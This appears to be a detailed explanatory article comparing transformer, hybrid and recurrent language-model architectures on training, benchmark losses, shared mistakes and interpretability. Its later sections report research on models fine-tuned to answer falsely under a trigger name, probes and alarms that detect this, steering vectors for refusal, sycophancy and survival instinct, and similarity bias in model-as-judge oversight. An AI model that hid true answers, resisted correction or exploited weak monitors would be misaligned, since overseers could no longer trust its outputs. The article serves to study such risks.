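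### Reinforcement learning gives each model its own data

Zhang and colleagues then trained Kimi Linear and the transformer on mathematics problems with answers that software can check. They used the same problem collection, algorithm and hyperparameters for both, and left out the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The two models began with similar accuracy on the training problems, but Kimi Linear improved faster and the gap gradually widened. It also improved faster and further on the MATH500 and AIME 2025 test sets. The researchers present these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, and report no repeated runs.

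The models did not train on the same data, so their results do not show that the hybrid learns more from identical data. Pretraining text is the same for every network, as are the example answers and preference pairs used to train the Olmo models. In reinforcement learning, the recipe supplies only the problems and the rule for rewarding answers. Each model generates the answers it learns from, so the training data of two models diverge from the first step.

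An invented example shows how this can magnify a small difference. Suppose that models can solve a certain kind of problem by working backwards, which succeeds 60% of the time, or by trial and error, which succeeds 30% of the time. The transformer works backwards in 2% of its attempts and the hybrid in 4%. A simple form of reinforcement learning keeps only the correct answers and trains the model to use each strategy as often as it occurs among them. If p is the share of attempts that work backwards, the share after one round is

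p′ = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.3(1 − p))

In its first 1,000 attempts, the transformer would produce about 12 correct answers by working backwards and the hybrid about 24. Each round doubles the odds of working backwards.

| Rounds | Transformer works backwards | Hybrid works backwards | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 14.3% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 39.5% | 57.1% | 17.6 |
| 8 | 83.9% | 91.4% | 7.5 |
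| 10 | 95.4% | 97.7% | 2.3 |

The gap grows almost ninefold and then closes as both models settle on the better strategy. An experimenter would therefore find a large difference between architectures after five rounds but a small one after ten. This fits Betker's view that models converge with enough training.

But the difference can become permanent if a model gets better at whatever it practises. Suppose each strategy's success rate is 20% plus 0.6 times the share of attempts that use it. A model that starts out working backwards 52% of the time will do so 70% of the time after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. A model that starts at 48% will almost never work backwards after ten rounds. Both models solve equally many problems throughout, so nobody could tell from their scores that they had learned opposite habits.

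Real algorithms are more complicated, and parts of Moonshot's recipe could limit this effect, such as continuing to train the models on a fixed set of example answers during reinforcement learning. Other parts could increase it. The team selects problems that are moderately difficult for the starting checkpoint, so if it did this separately for each model, the models would also have trained on different problems.

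The widening gap between the learning curves is therefore hard to interpret. Kimi Linear may learn better from rewards, or it may have started with slightly more useful behaviors that training magnified. Two transformers with different seeds would also generate different answers, so measuring the effect of architecture requires several reinforcement-learning runs of each architecture. Training both models on the same answers would make the data identical, but at least one model would be learning from answers it did not generate, which is a different kind of training.

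This is also a problem for the claim that the dataset is the model. If the dataset includes the answers a model writes during training, it depends partly on the architecture. If it includes only the problems and the reward rule, two models can share a dataset and still learn from different texts.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, moved in the opposite direction. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a hybrid with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. It has one block of full attention after every seven blocks of lightning attention, a form of linear attention. Its successor, M2, uses full attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) published on 30 October, the same day Zhang and colleagues released their paper.

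According to Sun, MiniMax's early hybrids looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and a long-text benchmark. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning (combining several pieces of information). The team designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun did not know whether those tests would predict real performance at still larger scales. He gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how large the deficits were.

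Sun also describes serious problems with numerical precision during M1's reinforcement learning, and says linear attention is much more sensitive to precision than full attention. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another trains the model on them, and rounding can make the two compute different probabilities for the same answer. Zhang and colleagues also had to correct for such a mismatch. Some apparent differences in how architectures learn could therefore come from their numerical implementation.

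Sun also warns that architectures behave very differently on different data distributions, and that an experiment on last month's mix might give the opposite result today. If so, Moonshot's result on a single mix may not apply to the next model, but Sun gives no measurements to support this either.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a mixture of full and sliding-window attention, not with the earlier linear hybrid. The table shows some of the scores.

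| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| **After pretraining** | | |
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| **After instruction tuning** | | |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| IFBench | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
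| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

Anyone who had tested only MMLU, MATH and word extraction at 32,000 tokens would have called the two designs equal. These scores are weak evidence of how a linear hybrid would have done, because a sliding window cuts off older text while a recurrent state keeps a compressed version of it. MiniMax also made the sliding-window models by converting a partly trained full-attention model. Sun says that the attention patterns used for retrieval form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them, so models trained with sliding windows from the start might have done better.

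Olmo Hybrid's success on long texts may be partly due to its baseline, Olmo 3, which has sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers. If sliding windows weaken retrieval from long texts as much as MiniMax found, Olmo 3 was easier to beat there than a transformer with full attention in every layer. Kimi Linear was compared with a full-attention transformer and still had the higher average.

Moonshot's results nevertheless show a hint of the weakness that MiniMax described. On Frames, whose questions require combining several documents, the transformer scored 60.5 and Kimi Linear 58.8. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, they scored 36.1 and 35.0. Moonshot's other two hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and one with rotary encodings, also trailed the transformer on both tests, and NVIDIA's hybrid had done worse on questions that combine documents. The differences are small,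 and all three of Moonshot's hybrids are compared with the same transformer run, so luck in that run could explain the pattern. The deficit may also grow with scale, and MiniMax's M1 has about fifteen times as many active parameters as Kimi Linear.

MiniMax then moved away from both designs. According to *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), the company previewed a sparse attention mechanism in May 2026, apparently for its M3 model. Sparse attention computes only some of the comparisons between tokens and does not have to compress the whole text into a fixed-size state.

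### No matched safety results

Neither Moonshot's nor MiniMax's comparison tests models for refusal, flattery or deception, so neither covers safety. Moonshot tested its matched models on knowledge, reasoning, code and long texts. The closest test to safety in MiniMax's comparison of full and sliding-window attention is IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the sliding-window model did better on it.

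Zhang and colleagues do report one result on hallucination. A longer-trained Kimi Linear scored 64.2 on FaithJudge, where higher is better, and Moonlight, an earlier Moonshot transformer, scored 56.0. Both were trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, but Kimi Linear has three times as many total parameters and scored 71.7 on GPQA-Diamond, against Moonlight's 24.7. The models differ too much to attribute the FaithJudge difference to architecture. The Kimi Linear checkpoint that Moonshot released is this longer-trained one, which has no matched transformer, so testing it for safety would not provide the missing comparison between matched models.

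## Whether equal loss brings equal test results and equal mistakes

Most of the comparisons so far measured which architecture reaches a lower loss or a higher score with a given amount of training. The claim that the dataset is the model also implies something stronger. Two architectures that reach the same loss on the same data, however long each takes, should do equally well on other tests and even get the same questions wrong.

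### Plotting one loss against another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested whether models with equal loss get equal test results. They trained Llama-style transformers and Mamba models on three text collections: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (a broader web collection) and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The largest transformer had 417 million parameters and the largest Mamba 420 million, and each trained on about 8 billion tokens. They also included models already trained by other groups, such as Pythia and the original Mamba family, and analysed over 6,000 checkpoints in all.

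At each checkpoint they measured the loss on five collections of text and nine multiple-choice tests. On the tests they counted only the loss on the correct answer, with the question as context. When they plotted a model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another, the checkpoints of each configuration fell close to a single loss-to-loss curve, which follows a shifted power law:

L_y = K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

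Here L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on those datasets that models trained on this data could reach with unlimited size and training, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Suppose, with invented figures, that E_x = 1.8, E_y = 2.5, K = 1.5 and κ = 0.8. A model with a loss of 2.8 on web text has a test loss of 1.5 × 1.0^0.8 + 2.5 = 4.00. When further training lowers its web loss to 2.3, its test loss falls to 1.5 × 0.5^0.8 + 2.5 = 3.36. If a transformer and a Mamba model share these constants, both will have a test loss of 3.36 when they reach a web loss of 2.3, even if one needs only half as many tokens to reach it. Different training data might change K to 1.7 and E_y to 3.0, and a model with a web loss of 2.3 would then have a test loss of 3.98.

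Compute does not appear in the formula because the derivation eliminates it. If both losses fall as power laws of compute C, with L_x − E_x = aC^(−p) and L_y − E_y = bC^(−q), then solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives the curve above, with κ = q/p and K = b/a^(q/p). An architecture that gets twice as much out of each unit of compute multiplies a by 2^(−p) and b by 2^(−q), and these changes cancel in K. A pure gain in efficiency, like the 35% of tokens that Olmo Hybrid saved, therefore moves a model along the curve faster without changing the curve. This makes loss-to-loss curves a good test of Betker's claim.

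### Data move the curve much more than architecture

The researchers compared models that differed in only one factor at a time. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially for both the transformer and Mamba, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Switching between the two architectures hardly moved it.

They summarised these shifts as the area between fitted curves over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. The area was 0.22 when the data changed and 0.02 when the architecture changed, and the architecture's effect was no larger than that of optimizer settings, model size or the length of training texts. The areas are only a rough guide because they include losses near zero, which no language model reaches.

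The table shows individual results for the largest models after about 8 billion tokens. The third column is the loss on held-out text from the model's training collection.

| Training data | Model | Loss on same kind of text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
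| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Transformer | 2.75 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Transformer | 3.17 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

Mamba and the transformer reached identical losses on text like their training data with all three training datasets. Their average test losses differ by 0.16 when trained on FineWeb-Edu and by 0.03 or less with the other two datasets. Changing the training data from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers the average test loss by 0.87 for Mamba and 0.74 for the transformer. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the pairs as closely matched, which is fair for the averages.

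ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, fits less well. Changing from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers Mamba's loss on it by 1.07 but the transformer's by 0.52. The benefit of the educational text therefore depends on the architecture, which is an interaction in the two-by-two experiment. A slightly smaller pair of models shows the same pattern, with drops of 1.24 and 0.55, and so do the harder ARC-Challenge questions at both sizes. Each figure comes from one checkpoint, so seed noise may contribute, but to produce this pattern it would have to favour the same architecture at both sizes.

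Transformers were also slightly better at predicting unfamiliar text. When models trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4 were tested on the Pile, the transformer's loss was lower in all four pairs, by 0.08 to 0.17, well above the 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the choice of seed. Among models trained on the Pile, the difference was at most 0.01. Architecture may therefore matter more on text unlike the training data, so the main result may not hold for unusual prompts.

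*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the main result. With a fixed mix of pretraining data, models that reach the same loss have a similar spread of capabilities, whether they differ in size, amount of data or even architecture, which was varied at random. The relation between loss and any one capability can still be hard to predict, and lower loss does not always bring a better score.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report a meta-analysis of existing data. They found that test performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. This does not contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, since two architectures can follow the same irregular curve. But the result makes it risky to infer from matching losses on nine tests that two architectures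 will have matching scores on a tenth.

Two models can have the same loss on a test's correct answers and still score differently on that test. For example, if a model raises the probability of the right option from 0.1 to 0.2, its loss on that option falls from 2.30 to 1.61. But it still answers wrongly if the probability of its most likely wrong option rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, although its loss there fell smoothly along the curve.

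Factors other than data can also move the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who grew a network in stages from a smaller one and found a markedly different relation between its loss and its accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also suspect that some public models departed from the usual curve because of weight tying, which uses the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. If they are right, this small architectural detail had more effect than replacing attention with Mamba.

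### Lookup and rare behaviour

The controlled part of the study used small models, short training runs and texts of at most 3,076 tokens. The public models are larger, but each group trained its models with different settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think it unlikely that larger models or longer texts would change the findings.

Equal loss brings similar results on short questions about knowledge and common sense, but it doesn't seem to on tasks that require finding something in a long text. The nine tests don't cover such tasks, because they all use short questions. Bae and colleagues' Mamba-2 had slightly lower loss than their transformer but made poorer use of long documents.

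Behaviour that is rare in the training text is even harder to see in an average loss. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the first word of a refusal. One network gives that word a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.22, so their losses on it differ by ln(0.60/0.22), or about one nat (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The difference in average loss is

1 / 100,000 = 0.00001

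The variation between seeds is about 2,000 times larger. Yet if developers sampled the two networks' answers in that situation, one would begin to refuse 60% of the time and the other 22%.

According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), lowering the loss per word by ΔL multiplies the probability of a text of n words by e^(nΔL). For the same difference of 0.00001 over a text of 100,000 tokens, the factor is e, or about 2.7. This matches the ratio between the probabilities 0.60 and 0.22 because the whole difference comes from one token.

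Refusals are more common in post-training data, but they still barely affect the average loss. If one token in 5,000 determines whether the model refuses, a difference of one nat on those tokens changes the average loss by 0.0002, a hundredth of the variation between seeds. Two architectures on the same loss-to-loss curve could therefore differ greatly in rare behaviour. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models that share a curve also resemble each other internally or behave alike. To detect differences in refusals, researchers would have to average the loss over only the tokens that determine them, as Arora and colleagues did for repeated word pairs, or count refusals directly.

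### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that each answer half the questions correctly might fail on the same half or on opposite halves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to distinguish these cases in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. CAPA measures how much more two models agree on multiple-choice questions than would be expected from their accuracy alone. It adjusts for accuracy because accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

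The formula is

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To find the observed agreement, c_obs, imagine that each model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. On each question, the chance that both draw the same option is the sum of the products of their probabilities, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the corresponding figure for two unrelated models. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has m options, then

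c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second the chance that both pick the same wrong option.

For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, with full confidence, and each gets 60 right. Unrelated models would agree on 41.3% of the questions (0.36 + 0.16/3). If these two are both right on 42 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12, they agree on 54%, and their CAPA is (0.54 − 0.413)/(1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.22. A CAPA of zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement.

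Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. For example, a model might give its top option out of ten a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. If the top option is right 30% of the time, two identical copies of this model have a CAPA of only about 0.01, although they always rank the same option first. A low value can therefore mean either that two models make different mistakes or that they have low confidence in their answers.

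### Falcon3 Mamba and its transformer sibling

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a different architecture makes a model's mistakes less similar to other models' mistakes. They compared Falcon3 Mamba 7B with Falcon3 7B, a transformer from the same developer, the Technology Innovation Institute. They also compared each of the two with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Both are transformers from other developers, and their accuracy was within 5% of the Mamba model's.

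| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may affect similarity less than training data and fine-tuning do. The base models are consistent with this, since the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba are more similar to each other than either is to a non-Falcon model. After instruction tuning, however, the Falcon transformer is more similar to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon Mamba.

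The table also contains evidence that architecture has an effect. In all four comparisons with an outside transformer, the Falcon transformer's CAPA is more than twice that of Falcon3 Mamba, as one would expect if transformers tend to make the same kinds of mistakes.

There are other possible explanations. If the Mamba model is less confident than the transformer, its CAPA with every other model will be lower. The Falcon transformer is also more accurate. Its base version scores 39.2% on MMLU-Pro in the developer's own tests, while the Mamba model scores about 30% (22.6 on a scale where guessing counts as zero). CAPA corrects for chance agreement, but Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes even after the correction. The differences between pairs also have no error bars, and there is no baseline from two transformers that differ only in their random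 seed.

### How much the two Falcon models share

The comparison would be much more informative if the Falcon models had trained on the same data, but they had quite different histories.

| | Falcon3 Mamba 7B | Falcon3 7B transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.8 trillion tokens, then 1.5 trillion more | 14 trillion tokens |
| Languages | Mainly English | English, French, Spanish and Portuguese |
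| Vocabulary | 65,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens |
| Post-training | 1.2 million examples | 1.2 million examples |

The Mamba model began as an earlier release, Falcon Mamba 7B. *Falcon Mamba*, by Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024), reports that most of that release's training data came from the data used for Falcon2-11B, an older transformer, without the multilingual part. According to the Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Base* (2024), the developer then continued training on web pages, code, scientific text and other "high quality" data. The transformer was pretrained separately, in what Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024) describes as a single large-scale run. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-7B-Base* (2024) lists similar categories of data for it, plus multilingual text. The two models probably trained on many of the same web pages, but they used different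 tokenizers, and the transformer trained on almost twice as many tokens.

Their post-training looks more alike. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct* (2024) lists 1.2 million examples of science and mathematics, conversation, code and safety. NVIDIA's *falcon3 7b instruct* gives the same number for the transformer but states that the training dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the examples are the same. The card for the Mamba base model also lists this post-training. This may be a copying error, but if not, the comparison of base models includes one that had already been instruction-tuned.

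The last part of pretraining alone can change a model's test results considerably. For roughly the final tenth of Falcon Mamba's training, Zuo and colleagues lowered the learning rate and added educational web pages, synthetic text and a small amount of instruction data. The model's score rose from 21.8% to 52.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 37.3% to 53.4% on TruthfulQA. They concluded that data quality and training strategy matter more than architecture. However, the lower learning rate probably accounts for some of the gain. Their comparison with transformers also used other developers' models, trained on other data, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.

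The Falcon comparison is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Pythia and the original Mamba would be a better pair, since they share their training text and tokenizer. Also comparing two Pythia models that differ only in random seed would show how much agreement to expect as a baseline.

### When one model checks another

Shared mistakes matter because developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers and to label training data. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second model with the same accuracy checks its work by answering the same questions. If their errors are unrelated, the checker will give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those 100 questions and disagree on the other 97. If the checker gives the same wrong answer on half of them, it will miss 50 mistakes. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy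 alone doesn't show how many mistakes it will miss.

Real language-model judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without access to the solutions. For every judge, scores rose with the graded model's similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a large Llama model correct on 67%, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama 51%.

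All nine judges were transformers, so the experiment does not show whether a Mamba judge would be less biased towards transformers. The same bias could affect comparisons between architectures. Olmo Hybrid's large lead on AlpacaEval, for instance, depends on another language model's judgments.

Similarity also limits how much one model can learn from another, partly because a similar teacher has less knowledge that the student lacks. In a further experiment, the researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model gained most on the tasks where its answers had differed most from the smaller one's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

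It may be getting harder to find models that can check each other's work without making the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes, and the trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers fine-tune on similar examples. If shared data are the main cause, training a Mamba model on the same text and examples as a transformer will do little to make their mistakes more independent.

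## Steering and planted falsehoods in Mamba and RWKV

Developers can look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activations as well as in its answers, and they can alter the activations to change what the model does. Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers. If the methods failed on recurrent networks, developers who changed architecture would lose some of their safety tools, even if the new models behaved exactly like the old ones. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran an early test of three such methods on Mamba and RWKV. They work at EleutherAI, the research group that made Pythia.

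### The residual stream, probes and steering vectors

Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all keep a vector of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector that enters layer l, and F_l is the layer's update, which includes attention in a transformer and a recurrent layer in Mamba or RWKV. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. A method that needs only h can therefore run unchanged on all these networks, though it might not work equally well on each.

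A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the residual stream. A linear probe computes a score w · h + b, where h is the residual stream vector, and researchers fit w and b to labeled examples.

A steering vector changes the residual stream instead of reading it. To make one, researchers run the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, and subtract the average activations:

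v_l = mean(h_l with the behaviour) − mean(h_l without it)

They then add m v_l to h_l while the model runs. The multiplier m sets the strength of the steering, and a negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour. For example, if the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector would be (2, 0), and a multiplier of −1 would lower the first activation by 2.

### How well the models match

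| Experiment | Recurrent model | Transformer | Same pretraining text? | Same fine-tuning data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, about 3 billion parameters | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B | Yes, SlimPajama | Yes, OpenHermes 2.5 |
| Steering, 7 billion | RWKV-5 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Not known | No |
| Reading predictions early | Mamba 1.4B and RWKV-4 1.5B | Pythia 1.4B | Yes, the Pile | No fine-tuning |
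| Planted falsehoods | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM 3B | Yes, SlimPajama | Yes, the same 11 tasks |

Mamba and BTLM are the most useful pair to compare. Both were pretrained on SlimPajama, a large cleaned collection of text, and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat examples. But different groups pretrained them with their own settings, so their full recipes differ. RWKV-5 and Llama 2 Chat are not a matched comparison at all, because Meta did the post-training for Llama 2 Chat.

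### Steering seven behaviours

The researchers used two-choice questions that Rimsky and colleagues assembled in 2023 for steering Llama 2. The questions cover seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction and changes), survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. One question asks whether the model would agree to a change that would make it use more slang.

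For each behaviour, the team computed a steering vector at every layer from the activations at the answer letter. They applied each vector with multipliers between about −3 and 3 and measured how much the probability of the relevant answer changed. Steering at the middle layers had the greatest effect in all four models.

Steering worked on both Mamba and BTLM, but only moderately. The largest change in Mamba was 0.15, for survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was about 0.2, for hallucination. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many behaviours, and sycophancy and refusal hardly moved in either model. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 had larger effects than RWKV-5 on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. RWKV-5 responded more predictably than Llama 2, in which stronger steering did not always produce a larger change.

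The difference between Mamba and BTLM is too small to show that Mamba is harder to steer. The researchers did not rescale the vectors to a common length, because vectors of equal length don't have equal effects in different models. A multiplier of 3 may therefore be a stronger intervention in one model than in the other. They also reported the result from the most responsive layer at each multiplier. If anything, this should have favoured Mamba, because Mamba networks have about twice as many layers as transformers of the same size and so have more chances of a high value.

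The results for refusal and sycophancy at 7 billion parameters may not be due to architecture, because steering barely changed these behaviours in BTLM, which is a transformer like Llama 2. Llama 2's post-training is a plausible alternative explanation. Meta's chat data may have given it a more distinct tendency to refuse than OpenHermes gave the other three models. Size could also explain the difference between the two transformers, since BTLM is less than half as large as Llama 2.

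These results also don't show how the models behave without steering. If steering raises the probability of a flattering answer from 0.20 to 0.35 in one model and from 0.70 to 0.85 in another, it has worked equally well on both, but the second model still gives flattering answers far more often. The experiment also used a separate vector for each model, unlike later work that transfers refusal directions from one model to another.

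### Steering the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer than transformers because of their compressed state, so they also computed steering vectors for the state itself, using the same subtraction of averages. These vectors cover the state-space layer's state and the few recent inputs that the short convolution keeps in Mamba, and the matrices that store information from earlier tokens in RWKV-5.

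Changing the state alone steered both models. Combining it with residual-stream steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either intervention alone, but always a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects. For Mamba's survival instinct, adding state steering slightly reduced the effect. The researchers' explanation is that a vector added to the residual stream already changes what the layers write into the state, so the two interventions partly do the same thing.

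State steering is practical because a single change can affect a whole answer. The team added ordinary steering vectors at every token while the model wrote, but changed RWKV-5's state only once, just before it began a story about dogs. A vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French. Another, made by subtracting an instruction to write about love from one to write about hate, produced a story about sullen dogs with charred fur.

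How long such a change lasts depends on how quickly the state fades. In the update rule for linear recurrent layers, a change ΔS to the state becomes ΔS A_1 A_2 … A_t after t tokens if the later inputs stay the same. If each transition shrinks the state by 1%, 37% of the change remains after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. But when the model generates text, the change also alters the later inputs, because the model's output is fed back into it. A French sentence in the output makes more French likely, so a change of language may persist where a subtler change, such as greater honesty, would fade. The stories are selected examples without success rates, so they can't show whether this happens.

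### Predictions from the middle layers

The second method reads a prediction from the residual stream before the network has finished. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the network's final output step to an intermediate vector as if the remaining layers did not exist. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Researchers train the matrix A_l and the vector b_l to bring the early prediction as close as possible to the final one. (This A_l is unrelated to the transition matrices.) Such a lens could show at what depth a model settles on an answer, or whether it switches answers along the way.

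The tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV-4 much as it had on transformers. Its predictions were better than the logit lens's at every layer and improved steadily with depth. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), plots Mamba and RWKV alongside a Pythia transformer of about the same size, all trained on the Pile.

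Mamba's early layers gave much worse predictions than those of the other two models, because the lens mostly returned the word Mamba had just read. The researchers attribute this to weight tying, the sharing of input and output weights that Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspected of shifting some loss-to-loss curves. Of the three models, only Mamba ties its weights. Someone who compared only the lens plots could easily have blamed Mamba's recurrence instead.

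### Models trained to answer falsely

A model may give a false answer even when its activations contain the true one. If a probe could recover the true answer, developers could catch dishonest answers to questions they cannot check themselves. Developers would have to train the probe on easy questions with known answers, and it would still have to work on hard questions that the model answers untruthfully.

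To test this, Paulo and colleagues repeated Mallen and Belrose's experiment on "quirky" models. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Mamba and 11 of BTLM, each on a different true-or-false task, such as checking sums or judging the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. The team then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

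The scores below are AUROC values. For a probe, this is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two columns on the right are for an alarm that is meant to distinguish Bob prompts from Alice prompts. It learns the normal pattern of the probe's scores across all layers on easy Alice questions, then measures how far a new case departs from that pattern.

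| Probing method | Truth, Mamba | Truth, BTLM | Alarm, Mamba | Alarm, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

These are averages over the 11 tasks. They differ from the paper's summary table in two cells, one of which gives BTLM 0.52 for contrast pairs instead of 0.71. The 0.52 is probably a copying error, because it is BTLM's score on a single task, squaring. Using it would make Mamba's advantage look much larger than it was.

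The probes recovered the truth slightly better from Mamba, and the alarm worked slightly better on the transformer, BTLM. Nearly half of Mamba's lead with logistic regression comes from multiplication, where the probe scored 0.83 on Mamba and 0.48 on BTLM. The difference-of-means probe scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the same task, so BTLM's activations did contain the answer, but logistic regression failed to find it.

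Some tasks also test the idea better than others. On hard Bob questions about capitals, the paper's tables give both models' own output a score of about 0.9. This suggests that the models still mostly gave true answers, so a probe had little to uncover. The planted falsehoods affected the models' answers most clearly in three other tasks. This table compares the models' own answers to hard Bob questions with the difference-of-means probe.

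| Task | Mamba's answers | Probe on Mamba | BTLM's answers | Probe on BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Addition | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Subtraction | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The answers scored well below 0.5 because the models systematically favored the false option. The probes still averaged 0.74 on Mamba and 0.72 on the transformer, so on these tasks the method worked about equally well on both. On modular addition the probes were near chance for both architectures, but there the models did little better than guessing even with Alice in the prompt, so the probes had little correct information to recover.

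An error rate this high would be a serious problem for a real lie detector. The probes also had to be trained on some truthful contexts. One unsupervised method, which searches for a truth-like direction without labels, scored about 0.7 when trained on Alice's prompts alone, but 0.54 on both architectures when trained on a mixture of Alice's and Bob's.

Planted falsehoods are also easier to study than real deception. The models had learned to imitate a person who makes mistakes, and nothing in their training rewarded them for hiding the truth from a probe. Because the researchers trained both models to answer falsely, the experiment cannot show whether Mamba or a transformer is more likely to become dishonest without such training.

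### Matching the features of Mamba and Pythia

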